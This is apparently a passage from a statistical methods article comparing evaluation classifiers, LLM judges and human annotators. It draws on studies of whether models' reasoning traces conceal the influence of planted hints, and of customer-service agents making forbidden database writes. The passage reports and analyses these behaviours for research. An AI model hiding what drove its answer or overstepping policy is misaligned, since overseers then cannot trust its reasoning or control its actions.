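Young's study of reasoning traces shows several of these signs at once, and its published counts are detailed enough to examine each one separately. The traces come from twelve open-weight models that answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Young's companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), gives the wording of the hints. One says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and another says that the model chose B in an earlier conversation. The other three present B as the answer key in the question's metadata, as the letter that an automated grader expects, or as the product of unauthorized access to the answer key.

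Young kept the 10,276 runs in which the model changed its answer to the hinted one, and asked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young calls a trace that does so faithful. Three classifiers judged every trace:

- The keyword patterns are 38 text-matching rules that look for phrases such as "the professor suggested".
- The pipeline accepts every trace that the patterns match and sends the rest to three language models, which vote.
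- The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, read all the traces on its own.

Young published a two-by-two table of the pipeline's and the judge's verdicts for each kind of hint:

| Kind of hint | Both faithful | Pipeline only | Judge only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 2,034 |
| Model's earlier answer | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 650 |
| Metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 1,531 |
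| Grader's expected letter | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 2,829 |
| Unauthorized access | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 3,232 |
| All | 6,439 | 2,046 | 722 | 1,069 | 10,276 |

The following measures come from those counts. A positive gap means that the pipeline called more traces faithful than the judge did.

| Kind of hint | Gap in rates (points) | Traces disputed | Kappa | Highest kappa the rates allow | Odds ratio |
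|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | +43.3 | 43.5% | 0.06 | 0.064 | 33 |
| Model's earlier answer | +33.1 | 49.1% | 0.11 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Metadata | −9.5 | 29.3% | 0.36 | 0.79 | 5.3 |
| Grader's expected letter | +2.9 | 19.2% | 0.42 | 0.91 | 8.7 |
| Unauthorized access | +9.0 | 17.7% | 0.35 | 0.67 | 9.4 |
| All | +12.9 | 26.9% | 0.28 | 0.65 | 4.7 |

### Net and gross disagreement

The gap between two methods' pass rates is their net disagreement, because cases that only one method passes cancel cases that only the other passes. Their gross disagreement is the share of cases on which their verdicts differ. Young's pipeline and judge have pass rates 12.9 points apart but disagree on 26.9% of traces, so a reader who saw only the two rates would miss about half the disagreement.

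The cancellation is strongest for the grader hints, where the two classifiers gave opposite verdicts on 543 of 2,829 traces but their faithfulness rates differ by only 2.9 points. Young writes that the choice of classifier barely matters for these hints, which is true of the rate. But the choice matters to someone looking for unfaithful traces to investigate, because the two classifiers would give them quite different lists.

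Young also observes that the cheapest classifier (the patterns, at 74.4%) and the most expensive (the judge, at 69.7%) agree more closely with each other than either does with the pipeline (82.6%). This is true of the overall rates, but on individual traces the patterns agree with the pipeline much more often than with the judge. The pipeline differs from the patterns only where its language models overturned a non-match, which happened on about 840 traces, or 8%. Each of those changes either created a disagreement with the judge or removed one. Since the pipeline and the judge differ on 2,768 traces, the patterns and the judge must differ on between about 1,928 and 3,608, or 19% to 35%.

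### A low kappa between nearly nested methods

For the professor hints, kappa is 0.06, which Young, following Landis and Koch, labels "slight" agreement. Despite the low kappa, the counts don't support the conclusion that the two classifiers have almost nothing in common.

The pipeline called 1,978 of the 2,034 professor traces faithful, and the judge called 1,097 faithful. With rates so far apart, kappa could not have exceeded 0.064, and the observed value is 0.060. The pipeline also accepted almost all the traces that the judge accepted. The judge accepted only 2 of the 56 traces that the pipeline rejected, compared with about 30 expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated.

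The odds ratio captures this relationship because the pass rates do not limit how high it can go. When the pipeline accepted a trace, the odds that the judge also accepted it were 1,095 to 883, or 1.24. When the pipeline rejected a trace, the odds that the judge accepted it were 2 to 54, or 0.037. The odds ratio is therefore about 33, compared with 1 for unrelated methods. The estimate is rough because the judge accepted only two of the traces the pipeline rejected, but even the lower end of the approximate 95% confidence interval (8 to 138) shows a strong association.

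Kappa is higher for hints about the model's earlier answer (0.11), but the two classifiers are close to unrelated on those traces. The odds ratio is only 2.0, and the classifiers' rates would have allowed a kappa as high as 0.40. Ranking the two kinds of hint by kappa therefore gives the wrong order for anyone who wants to know whether the methods track the same thing.

All five McNemar tests are significant, with statistics from 12.7 for the grader hints to 877 for the professor hints, but they can't show whether the verdicts are nested or nearly unrelated.

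### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young attributes the disagreement to the classifiers measuring different things. Keyword patterns detect whether the reasoning *mentions* the hint. The judge is prompted to assess whether the hint is "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning *depends* on it to reach the answer. In Young's example, a trace mentions the professor's choice of B, states a plan to analyze the chemistry carefully, and then also arrives at B. The patterns match the reference to the professor, so the pipeline labels the trace faithful. The judge classifies the reference as incidental and labels the trace unfaithful.

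The pipeline mixes the two constructs. According to Young's companion paper, the pipeline's three language models received the same load-bearing prompt as the judge, but they saw only traces that the patterns had missed. At the overall rates, the patterns alone identified about 90% of the traces that the pipeline accepted. Professor hints are easy to mention in passing, which explains why 883 of the 885 disputes about traces with those hints are in the same direction.

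The appropriate construct depends on the purpose. A mention of the hint is enough for a monitor that checks whether someone slipped one into the prompt, but a researcher who wants to know whether the reasoning gives the real grounds for the answer needs to test for dependence on the hint. The model in Young's example had given a different answer before it saw the hint, so its "careful analysis" may well hide the professor's influence, and its mention of the hint is weak evidence of honesty.

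The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B falls from first under the pipeline (98.9%) to seventh under the judge (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). Qwen's fall is partly due to the professor hints, where the judge accepted only 24.2% of its traces, compared with 96.4% for the grader hints. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is first or second under both classifiers, and Seed-1.6-Flash is last under both.

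Young concludes that the gap between mention and dependence "is not measurement error; it is construct divergence". This is convincing for the professor hints, but it can't explain all the disagreement. The pipeline checks whether a trace mentions the hint, and the judge applies the stricter standard of whether the trace openly depends on it, so any trace the judge accepts should also pass the pipeline. But the judge accepted 722 traces that the pipeline rejected, 297 of them with metadata hints. In each case, either the pipeline missed an acknowledgment or the judge saw one that wasn't there.

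The judge may have been too lenient, or the pipeline may have missed some acknowledgments. Young describes a trace that calls answer D "most consistent with the expected format", which the judge generously read as an implicit reference to the metadata. But the pipeline's language models read only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Nine of the twelve evaluated models had a median reasoning length above or very close to 1,000 tokens, so an acknowledgment near the end could easily have been cut off.

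### What Young's data leave open

No human labelled any of the traces, so the study can't show which classifier is more accurate, even under a single definition of what is being measured. It also reports no repeat runs of the judge. All the classifiers ran at temperature 0, so frequent changes in verdict between runs are unlikely but possible.

Young's column of pattern rates for each kind of hint is also inconsistent with the other published figures. Weighting those rates by the number of traces gives 81.9% overall, not 74.4%. The rates by model average to about 74.4%, so the error is probably in the column by hint. That column implies that the pipeline's language models rescued fewer than 1% of traces, whereas the overall figures imply 8%. The comparison of pipeline and judge is unaffected, because its five tables add up to the published totals.

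Young's confidence intervals are also too narrow because they treat the 10,276 traces as independent, when the traces come from only 498 questions, each of which can appear up to 60 times. The interval for the pipeline's rate is 81.9% to 83.3%.

### Later work on hint tests

Young took the hint test from a 2025 Anthropic study, which reported the 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young worded the hints more explicitly, which may partly explain Young's higher rates. Later studies have raised doubts about the test itself, and those doubts apply to every classifier that judges its traces.

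The hint may not have caused the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected problems on which a model moved from a wrong answer to the hinted one, then gave the model a fresh attempt without the hint. The model solved 59% of them. On many of these problems, then, the model might have changed its answer anyway, and reasoning that leaves out the hint would not be concealing its influence. Classifiers could agree perfectly on whether such a trace discloses the hint's influence even when the hint had none.

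Newer tests are designed to exclude these chance changes. *CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that suggest wrong answers and only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. The questions are open-ended, so a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Young's hints also suggest wrong answers, but the questions were multiple-choice and the model's original answer did not have to be correct. Without hints, the twelve models' accuracy ranged from 67.7% to 90.9%.

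Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a model's reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful just because it omits a hint. They say that a model computes many things in parallel and any explanation in words has to leave some of them out, so the reasoning may be incomplete without being misleading. This is a reasonable point about explanations in general, but it is less reassuring when the omitted factor changed the answer.

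Other measures of faithfulness involve editing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or removing the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model, rather than checking the text for acknowledgments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained models to improve on one such measure and examined whether the others improved too. It concludes that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers shouldn't treat them as interchangeable. This supports Young's main claim with a different kind of evidence, since gains on one measure would transfer to the others if they all tracked one property.

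### Classifiers built for different purposes

Safety classifiers are a simpler example of methods that measure different constructs under one name. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, ran four classifiers on the responses of five older chat models to four safety benchmarks. Of the 24 kappas between pairs of classifiers, 22 were below 0.20.

The two exceptions make sense given what the classifiers detect. On the HarmBench benchmark, kappa was 0.384 between a classifier that detects refusals and one that detects compliance with a harmful request, which are nearly opposites. On RealToxicityPrompts, it was 0.331 between two classifiers of toxic language. Gugg and colleagues suspect that shared training data or similar architectures explain the higher agreement, but a shared purpose seems at least as likely. A toxicity classifier and a compliance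 classifier should disagree about polite instructions for making a weapon, because the instructions contain no toxic language. Very different pass rates probably lower many of the kappas further.

Classifiers can also disagree because they read different inputs, such as the conversation and the final database in Im's study of airline agents.

### Cases that divide experts

Human experts may disagree because a case is ambiguous, but ambiguity is hard to distinguish from carelessness, inconsistency and missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an AI model's medical answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Since they passed about 77% of answers, they would have disagreed about 35% of the time by chance, which implies a kappa of roughly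 0.36.

Differences in strictness between physicians explain very little of the disagreement. Physician identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points.

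The most informative result concerns ambiguity. A separate panel of physicians had tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more on medically ambiguous questions than on clear ones. Disagreement was about twice as common when the prompt lacked information, a problem evaluators can fix. But the tags for these features explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, so most of it has no known cause. Physicians also split more often on answers of middling quality, though this is partly circular because the study used the same physicians' verdicts to measure quality.

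Some of the unexplained disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent in their own verdicts. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't distinguish lasting differences of opinion from verdicts that the same physician would reverse the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same atypical sample twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

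Many researchers now treat disagreement between human annotators, which they call human label variation, as information about the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that this variation reflects real ambiguity and subjectivity, and that forcing a single label erases legitimate differences in values. It cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

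A good deal of the variation simply comes from poor labelling. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists inattention, fatigue and misread instructions among the sources of disagreement, and separates them from cases where two different labels are both valid. It also points out that errors differ in severity, since confusing neighbouring categories on a scale usually does less harm than confusing distant ones.

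Both sides accept that the two kinds of disagreement exist, so the useful question is how much each contributes on a given task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that partly answers this by separating item difficulty, stable differences between annotators, and variation within one annotator. There is a stable difference, for example, if a medically trained annotator labels a claim about vitamin D correctly every time and a colleague gets it wrong every time. There is variation within one annotator if someone accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it on a second reading. Chew and colleagues fitted the model to a dataset with several labels for each item and found evidence of all three sources.

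The model also helps test whether items in a task seem to have one correct label each or valid labels that differ between people. If each item has one correct label, combining the annotators' votes is reasonable. If valid labels differ, a majority vote discards some of them, and an LLM judge that gives the minority label is not necessarily wrong.

### A diagnostic order

The checks work best in a particular order, because each one removes an explanation that could mislead the next.

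1. **Measure self-agreement.** Run each method at least twice on the same cases with nothing changed, and for human reviewers, repeat a subset after a delay. If the flip rates are large enough to account for most of the disagreement, take a majority over several runs before going further. In Yagubyan's data, a majority needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, although steadier judges should need far fewer.

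2. **Check the direction.** Count the disputed cases that go each way. If nearly all go one way and the methods are stable, different strictness is the likely cause. Where a method returns a score, moving its cutoff until the pass rates match shows how much of the disagreement strictness explains.

3. **Break the counts down by kind of case.** In Young's data, 74% of all disputed traces go the pipeline's way, which looks like a moderate difference in strictness. Separated by hint, the figure is 99.8% for the professor hints and 34% for the metadata hints, so no single difference in strictness fits both. The kinds should come from the design of the test set, such as topic, prompt type or difficulty. Kinds chosen after looking at the disagreements will show patterns that arose by chance.

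4. **Read a sample of disputed cases.** Sample separately from the cases that only one method passed and those that only the other passed, since the causes may differ. Two people should read each case without knowing which method gave which verdict, and record whether they see a clear mistake, a different reading of the criterion, missing information or a real ambiguity. Thirty cases from each group are enough to find the common causes. If a cause appears in none of the thirty, it probably accounts for less than 10% of that group.

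## When does high disagreement mean that methods hold complementary information?

Two methods are complementary if using both gives better verdicts than using the better one alone. Some disagreement is necessary, since a method that always gives the same verdict as another adds nothing, but it isn't enough. A 20% disagreement rate can come from two accurate methods that make different mistakes, or from an accurate method and a poor one.

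### How disagreement depends on error

Suppose that every case has one right verdict, pass or fail, and that two methods have error rates e1 and e2. Let f be the double-fault rate, the share of cases that both methods get wrong. On a disputed case, exactly one of the two is wrong. Only method 1 is wrong on a share e1 − f of cases, and only method 2 on a share e2 − f. The disagreement rate d is the sum of these:

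d = (e1 − f) + (e2 − f) = e1 + e2 − 2f

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) uses a form of this identity to examine when a model's agreement with a second model can be used to estimate its accuracy. Accuracy and agreement differ by e2 − 2f, so they are equal when the first model shares half of the second model's errors. In the paper's example, two models each get two of four cases wrong and share one error, so accuracy and agreement are both 50%.

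The identity lets a team that knows only d bound the methods' error rates. Since f can't be negative, e1 + e2 is at least d, so at least one method errs on d/2 or more of the cases. The two error rates also can't differ by more than d, so if a method disagrees with a reliable one on 3% of cases, their error rates are within 3 percentage points of each other.

The double-fault rate sets the limit on what the pair can achieve. A perfect chooser, who always picked the right verdict when the methods disagreed, would still err on f, because on those cases neither method offers the right verdict. If method 1 is the better one, the chooser's advantage over it is

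e1 − f = (d − (e2 − e1)) / 2

So the room for improvement is half of whatever disagreement remains after subtracting the gap between the error rates. The two pairs below each judge 100 cases and disagree on 20:

| | Separate mistakes | One poor method |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods right | 78 | 78 |
| Only method 1 wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Only method 2 wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Error rate of method 1 | 12% | 2% |
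| Error rate of method 2 | 12% | 22% |
| Disagreement | 20% | 20% |
| Errors of a perfect chooser | 2% | 2% |
| Chooser's gain over the better method | 10 points | 0 points |

The two pairs have the same disagreement, double-fault rate and average error rate, but the first is worth combining, while in the second the team should drop method 2. Two methods can also disagree on 20% of cases while sharing many more errors. If each errs on 30% of cases, including 20% where both err, they disagree on 20%, and the perfect chooser would still be wrong on one case in five.

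A perfect chooser can show a large gain even when the methods contain no useful information. Two coin tosses disagree on half of all cases and are both wrong on a quarter, so a perfect chooser between them would be right 75% of the time, with all the information coming from the chooser. In practice, it matters whether something observable, such as the kind of case or the direction of the dispute, indicates which method to believe.

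The identity also assumes only two possible verdicts. With more, two methods can both be wrong but give different verdicts, and such cases count as both double faults and disagreements. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so roughly 40% of their double faults were also disagreements.

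### A judge, a database and a rule

Im's study of customer-service agents has high disagreement, stable verdicts and human labels, which lets us work out how useful the disagreement is. Im used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a company's database, but must follow a written policy. The agents, which ran on GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks 24 times each, for 2,160 runs. Im applied the database comparison, the LLM judge and the small rule about database changes to every run. The database comparison also checks that the agent took the actions in the benchmark's reference answer. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, received the conversation and the log of the agent's actions but neither the policy nor the reference answer. Im called it twice per run and counted a split as a pass. Im also ran the same judge with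 the policy in its prompt.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 runs without seeing any method's verdict. Besides handling and policy, they recorded whether the agent's *commitment* was right, meaning that it changed the database when it should have and otherwise left it alone. Their independent labels matched on 84.2% of runs for handling and 75.0% for commitment, and they settled the differences by discussion. The labels are therefore a reasonable reference standard with some error. Im's main conclusions held when the analysis used only the labels on which both had initially agreed.

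The judge rarely contradicted itself, but it disagreed with the database comparison on 946 runs (43.8%). Whichever property counts as correctness, one of the two methods must have been wrong on at least half of those runs, or 21.9% of all runs. The disagreement was almost entirely one-sided. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the database comparison, and failed 17 of the 1,153 runs that passed it.

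So the judge added almost nothing for finding failures. A team that flagged every run that failed either method would have 1,024 runs to investigate, compared with 1,007 from the database comparison alone. Someone who saw only the 43.8% might have expected the judge to find many failures that the database comparison missed.

The judge could still be useful in the other direction, by pointing to runs that the database comparison wrongly failed. Im estimates from the labels that these are 11.2% of all runs, or about 240. On correct handling, the database comparison was wrong on an estimated 18.2% of runs and the judge on 41.6%. With d at 43.8%, the identity gives a double-fault rate of about 8%, so always choosing the correct method when the two disagree would give an error rate about 10 points lower than the database comparison's.

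But the judge's verdicts would hardly help with that choice. The judge wrongly failed only 1.8% of runs, so it must have passed at least 200 of the roughly 240 runs that the database comparison wrongly failed. It also passed nearly all the runs that the database comparison correctly failed. About 24% of the database comparison's 1,007 failures were mistakes, as were between 22% and 26% of the 929 that the judge passed. A reviewer looking for wrongly failed runs would do about as well picking at random from all the database comparison's failures as from those the judge passed.

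The labels for policy compliance resemble the coin tosses. By the same calculation, a perfect chooser would beat the better method by 21 points, but both methods agreed with the labels less often than a rule that marks every run compliant.

### What the rule caught and what it missed

The labelled sample included 11 runs with a forbidden write, in which the agent changed the database on a task that called for no change. The database comparison and the small rule marked all 11 as failures. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im had shortened long transcripts for the judge, so Im repeated the test with full ones. The judge then caught one of the 11 without the policy and none with it.

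The rule's perfect score is less informative than the judge's score, because Im's criterion for a forbidden write includes the condition that the rule checks. A judge that reads a polite conversation and a log of the agent's actions could have noticed that the cancellation was forbidden.

The rule also missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the annotators found a commitment error. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but the change had the wrong content or came at the wrong time. The rule checks only whether a change happened, so it can't detect these errors.

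Im also tried a stronger judge, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol. The results below are for the 120 labelled runs, and the judges read full transcripts:

| Method | Forbidden writes missed (of 11) | Commitment errors caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | 0 | 40 | 9 |
| Small rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini judge | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini judge with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
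| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |

With the policy in its prompt, the stronger judge caught every forbidden write but marked 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct as failures. Its agreement with the labels for correct handling fell from 73.7% to 58.0%. It would disagree with the lenient judge on a large share of runs, mostly because of its strictness.

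The stronger judge without the policy seems to complement the rule much better. Im did not test a combination, but the rule caught the 6 forbidden writes that this judge missed, so together they caught at least 40 of the 53 commitment errors, as many as the database comparison did. Between them they failed 11 to 13 of the fully correct runs, compared with 9 for the database comparison. The database comparison needs a full reference answer for each task, whereas the rule needs only one fact, whether the task calls for a change. The judge lacks that fact, but it reads the conversation and so can find errors that the rule can't detect. The sample is small, but the two methods plausibly hold complementary information.

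### Rules for combining two methods

A team with two pass/fail methods usually chooses among these rules:

- Flag a case if either method flags it. Only cases that both methods miss get through, but every false alarm from either method counts.
- Flag a case if both methods flag it. A false alarm needs both methods to make the same mistake, but each method's misses become misses of the combination.
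- Accept the verdict when the methods agree, and escalate disputed cases to a person or a stronger method.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are bad. Method A finds 80 of them and method B finds 70, and each wrongly flags 90 of the 900 good answers. If their errors are independent, the rules give these results:

| | Bad answers found (of 100) | Good answers flagged (of 900) | Answers sent to a reviewer |
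|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| B alone | 70 | 90 | 0 |
| Flag if either does | 94 | 171 | 0 |
| Flag if both do | 56 | 9 | 0 |
| Escalate disputes to a perfect reviewer | 94 | 9 | 200 |

Flagging an answer when either method flags it finds 14 more bad answers than A alone but adds 81 false alarms, about six for each extra bad answer found. That may be acceptable when the error is a missed drug interaction but not when it is a clumsy sentence. If A returns a score, the fair comparison is with A at a looser cutoff that flags the same number of answers, because loosening A's cutoff may find as many bad answers as adding a second method.

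The two automatic rules together always make as many errors as the two methods together. Here, flagging an answer when either method flags it makes 177 errors, and flagging it only when both do makes 53. The total is 230, the same as A's 110 plus B's 120. So if one rule makes fewer errors than the average of the two methods, the other must make more. Requiring both methods to flag an answer makes the fewest errors here only because bad answers are rare, and it misses 44 of them.

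Escalation is the only rule that can approach the perfect chooser, but a reviewer must spend time on every disputed case. Reviewers also make mistakes. One who is wrong on 10% of the 200 disputed answers adds 20 errors to the 15 double faults, which the reviewer never sees because the methods agree on them.

When disagreement is one-sided, the two automatic rules add little. Flagging a case when either method flags it gives nearly the same verdicts as the stricter method, and flagging it only when both do gives nearly the same verdicts as the more lenient one. In Im's data, the judge failed 95 runs, and the database comparison also failed 78 of them. Escalating the disagreements would have sent 946 runs to a reviewer.

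Flagging a case when either of two methods flags it works well if the methods miss different things. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of AI agents that carry out clinical tasks. A rule-based checker detected 71% of the faults, a majority vote of LLM judges detected 87%, and the two combined detected 97%. If their misses were independent, the combination would detect about 96%, so the misses overlapped no more than expected by chance. The benchmark's own grader detected 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check, so a method with a high overall detection rate can still miss every fault of one type.

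Reading a set of rules often shows which faults they will miss. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested eight rules on agent runs with planted faults, and they caught every fault of four types and none of two others. No rule checked the required order of the agent's tool calls or its reply to the user. An added rule about the order caught all 50 faults of one missed type with no false alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real agent runs that the study's checker passed. False-alarm rates measured on clean test runs can therefore be far lower than the rates on real runs.

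A single method can also accumulate false alarms if it flags a case whenever any of its checks fails. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests programs that look for false citations, found that LLM verifiers of this kind detected 97 to 99% of false citations but also flagged 43 to 48% of genuine ones. A conservative rule-based program detected 82% of false citations and flagged 5% of genuine ones. If 2% of citations are false, about one in four of the rule-based program's flags is correct, compared with about one in 24 of the LLM verifiers' flags.

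Requiring agreement has the opposite drawback, which is low coverage. *Theoria* (2026) compares a system that verifies reasoning step by step with two LLM judges that assess the whole argument. Requiring the system and one of the judges to agree raised precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) to 95–96%, 4 to 5 points above any single method. But coverage was only 42–47%, which left more than half the problems undecided.

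The same study found that the three methods made errors on 15 problems, and that at least one method avoided the error on 13 of them (87%). It describes those 13 as recoverable by combining the approaches. That figure assumes a perfect chooser and is based on only 15 problems. A real combination would recover fewer because it has to work out which method is right.

A method can be the only one to flag many cases just because it flags most cases. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), a rule checker was the only one of four methods to flag 95 agent runs. The other three methods had 18 such runs in total. The published counts imply that the rule checker flagged 338 of about 456 runs, or 74%. It flagged 78% of the runs that at least one other method flagged and 66% of the rest. A method that flagged 74% of runs at random would also be the only one to flag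 many of them. Someone has to read a sample of the 95 to find out how many are real problems.

### Can a diversity measure predict a better ensemble?

Machine-learning researchers studied this problem before LLM judges existed because they wanted to combine classifiers into ensembles, usually by majority vote. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) summarises the early theory. In 1990, Hansen and Salamon proved that if classifiers make independent errors and are wrong less than half the time on a case, the ensemble's expected error on that case falls toward zero as more of them vote. In 1995, Krogh and Vedelsby showed that an ensemble's error equals its members' average error minus a term for their disagreement. The ideal was therefore a set of highly accurate classifiers that disagree as much as possible. However, high accuracy limits disagreement, since two classifiers that each err on 3% of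 cases can disagree on at most 6%.

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) is the classic test of whether disagreement can guide the choice of ensemble members. It collects ten measures of diversity, including the average pairwise disagreement rate, the average double-fault rate and a multi-rater form of kappa. All ten are computed from a table showing whether each classifier was right or wrong on each case.

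Two ensembles can get the same score on such a measure even if the majority vote is always right in one and always wrong in the other. Suppose two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so the majority is always right. If a copy of the bad classifier replaces one of the good ones, the majority is always wrong. Yet one of the ten measures, based on how evenly the votes split, gives both ensembles its maximum score, and the average pairwise disagreement rate is two thirds in both.

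Kuncheva and Whitaker then measured the rank correlation between diversity and accuracy in four experiments. Rank correlation is 1 when one quantity always rises as the other rises, and −1 when one always falls as the other rises.

The first experiment used simulated ensembles of three, five or nine classifiers with nearly equal accuracy, in which every pair was about equally dependent. The measures predicted the majority vote's gain in accuracy over the best single classifier very well, with absolute rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.99.

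The second experiment kept the accuracies equal but let the dependence vary between pairs. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on exactly 18 of 30 cases. For most of the measures, including disagreement and double fault, the rank correlation with the accuracy of the majority vote fell to 0.52. In one ensemble, the pairs disagreed on 51% of cases on average and their errors were slightly negatively correlated. Its majority vote was still right on only 56.7% of cases, compared with 60% for each classifier alone.

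The third experiment used real data on 569 breast masses that doctors had classified as benign or malignant. It covered 14,700 ensembles of three classifiers, each using only some of ten measurements. The rank correlations between the diversity measures and the majority vote's improvement over the best single classifier were only 0.17 to 0.38 in absolute value. The fourth experiment used ensembles of nine, trained in two ways on two datasets, and the average correlation between diversity and accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.30.

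The identity explains much of this pattern. In the second experiment, every classifier had an error rate of 40%, so average disagreement was exactly 80% minus twice the average double-fault rate. The two measures contained the same information, so their correlations were identical. In the real data, the error rates varied, so higher disagreement could mean fewer shared errors or a less accurate member.

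Double fault often did better than disagreement in the fourth experiment, with a correlation of −0.95 in one setting. This isn't surprising, because double fault counts shared errors directly and accurate classifiers have few errors to share. Kuncheva and Whitaker note this link and say that a diversity measure shouldn't simply be a substitute for the ensemble's accuracy. They conclude that it is unclear whether diversity measures have practical value in designing ensembles, but allow that the relationship between diversity and accuracy might be stronger with training methods that deliberately produce varied classifiers.

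*When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) gives a more precise condition, based on the ratio of disagreement to the average error rate. When the ratio is small, majority voting can't improve much on the average member. For pass/fail verdicts, a ratio of at least 1 guarantees some improvement if the ensemble meets a condition the paper calls competence. But beating the average member is a low standard if one member is much better than the rest. Both pairs of methods in the 100-case table have a ratio of 20/12, about 1.7, but in one pair, no way of combining the two methods can improve on the better one.

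### Shared errors between language models

When both methods are language models, their mistakes tend to coincide. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a coefficient called CAPA. It has the same form as kappa, but it corrects for chance using the models' accuracy instead of their pass rates. It also uses the probabilities the models assign to the answers, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

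Goel and colleagues asked nine judge models to mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes on a multiple-choice version resembled the judge's, the higher the judge's marks for it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

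Kim and colleagues show how shared errors can produce such a bias. They used one model as the judge and marked other models against its answers. Models less accurate than the judge scored higher than they should have, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Models more accurate than the judge lost credit on questions the judge got wrong. Choosing a judge from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because more accurate models had more similar errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models.

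Goel and colleagues also found evidence that different mistakes can be useful. They trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. The stronger models started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points on average, finishing 3.3 points above the weaker models. The gain was larger when the two models' errors were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

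To find the source of the gains, Goel and colleagues compared each weak teacher with a copy of the strong model trained on the correct answers. On questions that the teacher got right and this copy got wrong, the student trained by the teacher was right 42.2% of the time. The student must have learned something from the teacher that training on the correct answers had not brought out. They acknowledge that the results are correlations. Establishing cause would require making one model less similar to another without making it worse.

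Reducing the similarity may matter less than improving the accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the double-fault rate in terms of the two error rates and the correlation ρ between the errors:

f = e1 × e2 + ρ × √(e1(1 − e1) × e2(1 − e2))

They apply the formula to false claims that both models accept, but it holds for double faults in general. If two methods each err on 20% of cases and ρ is 0.36, f is 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces f to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

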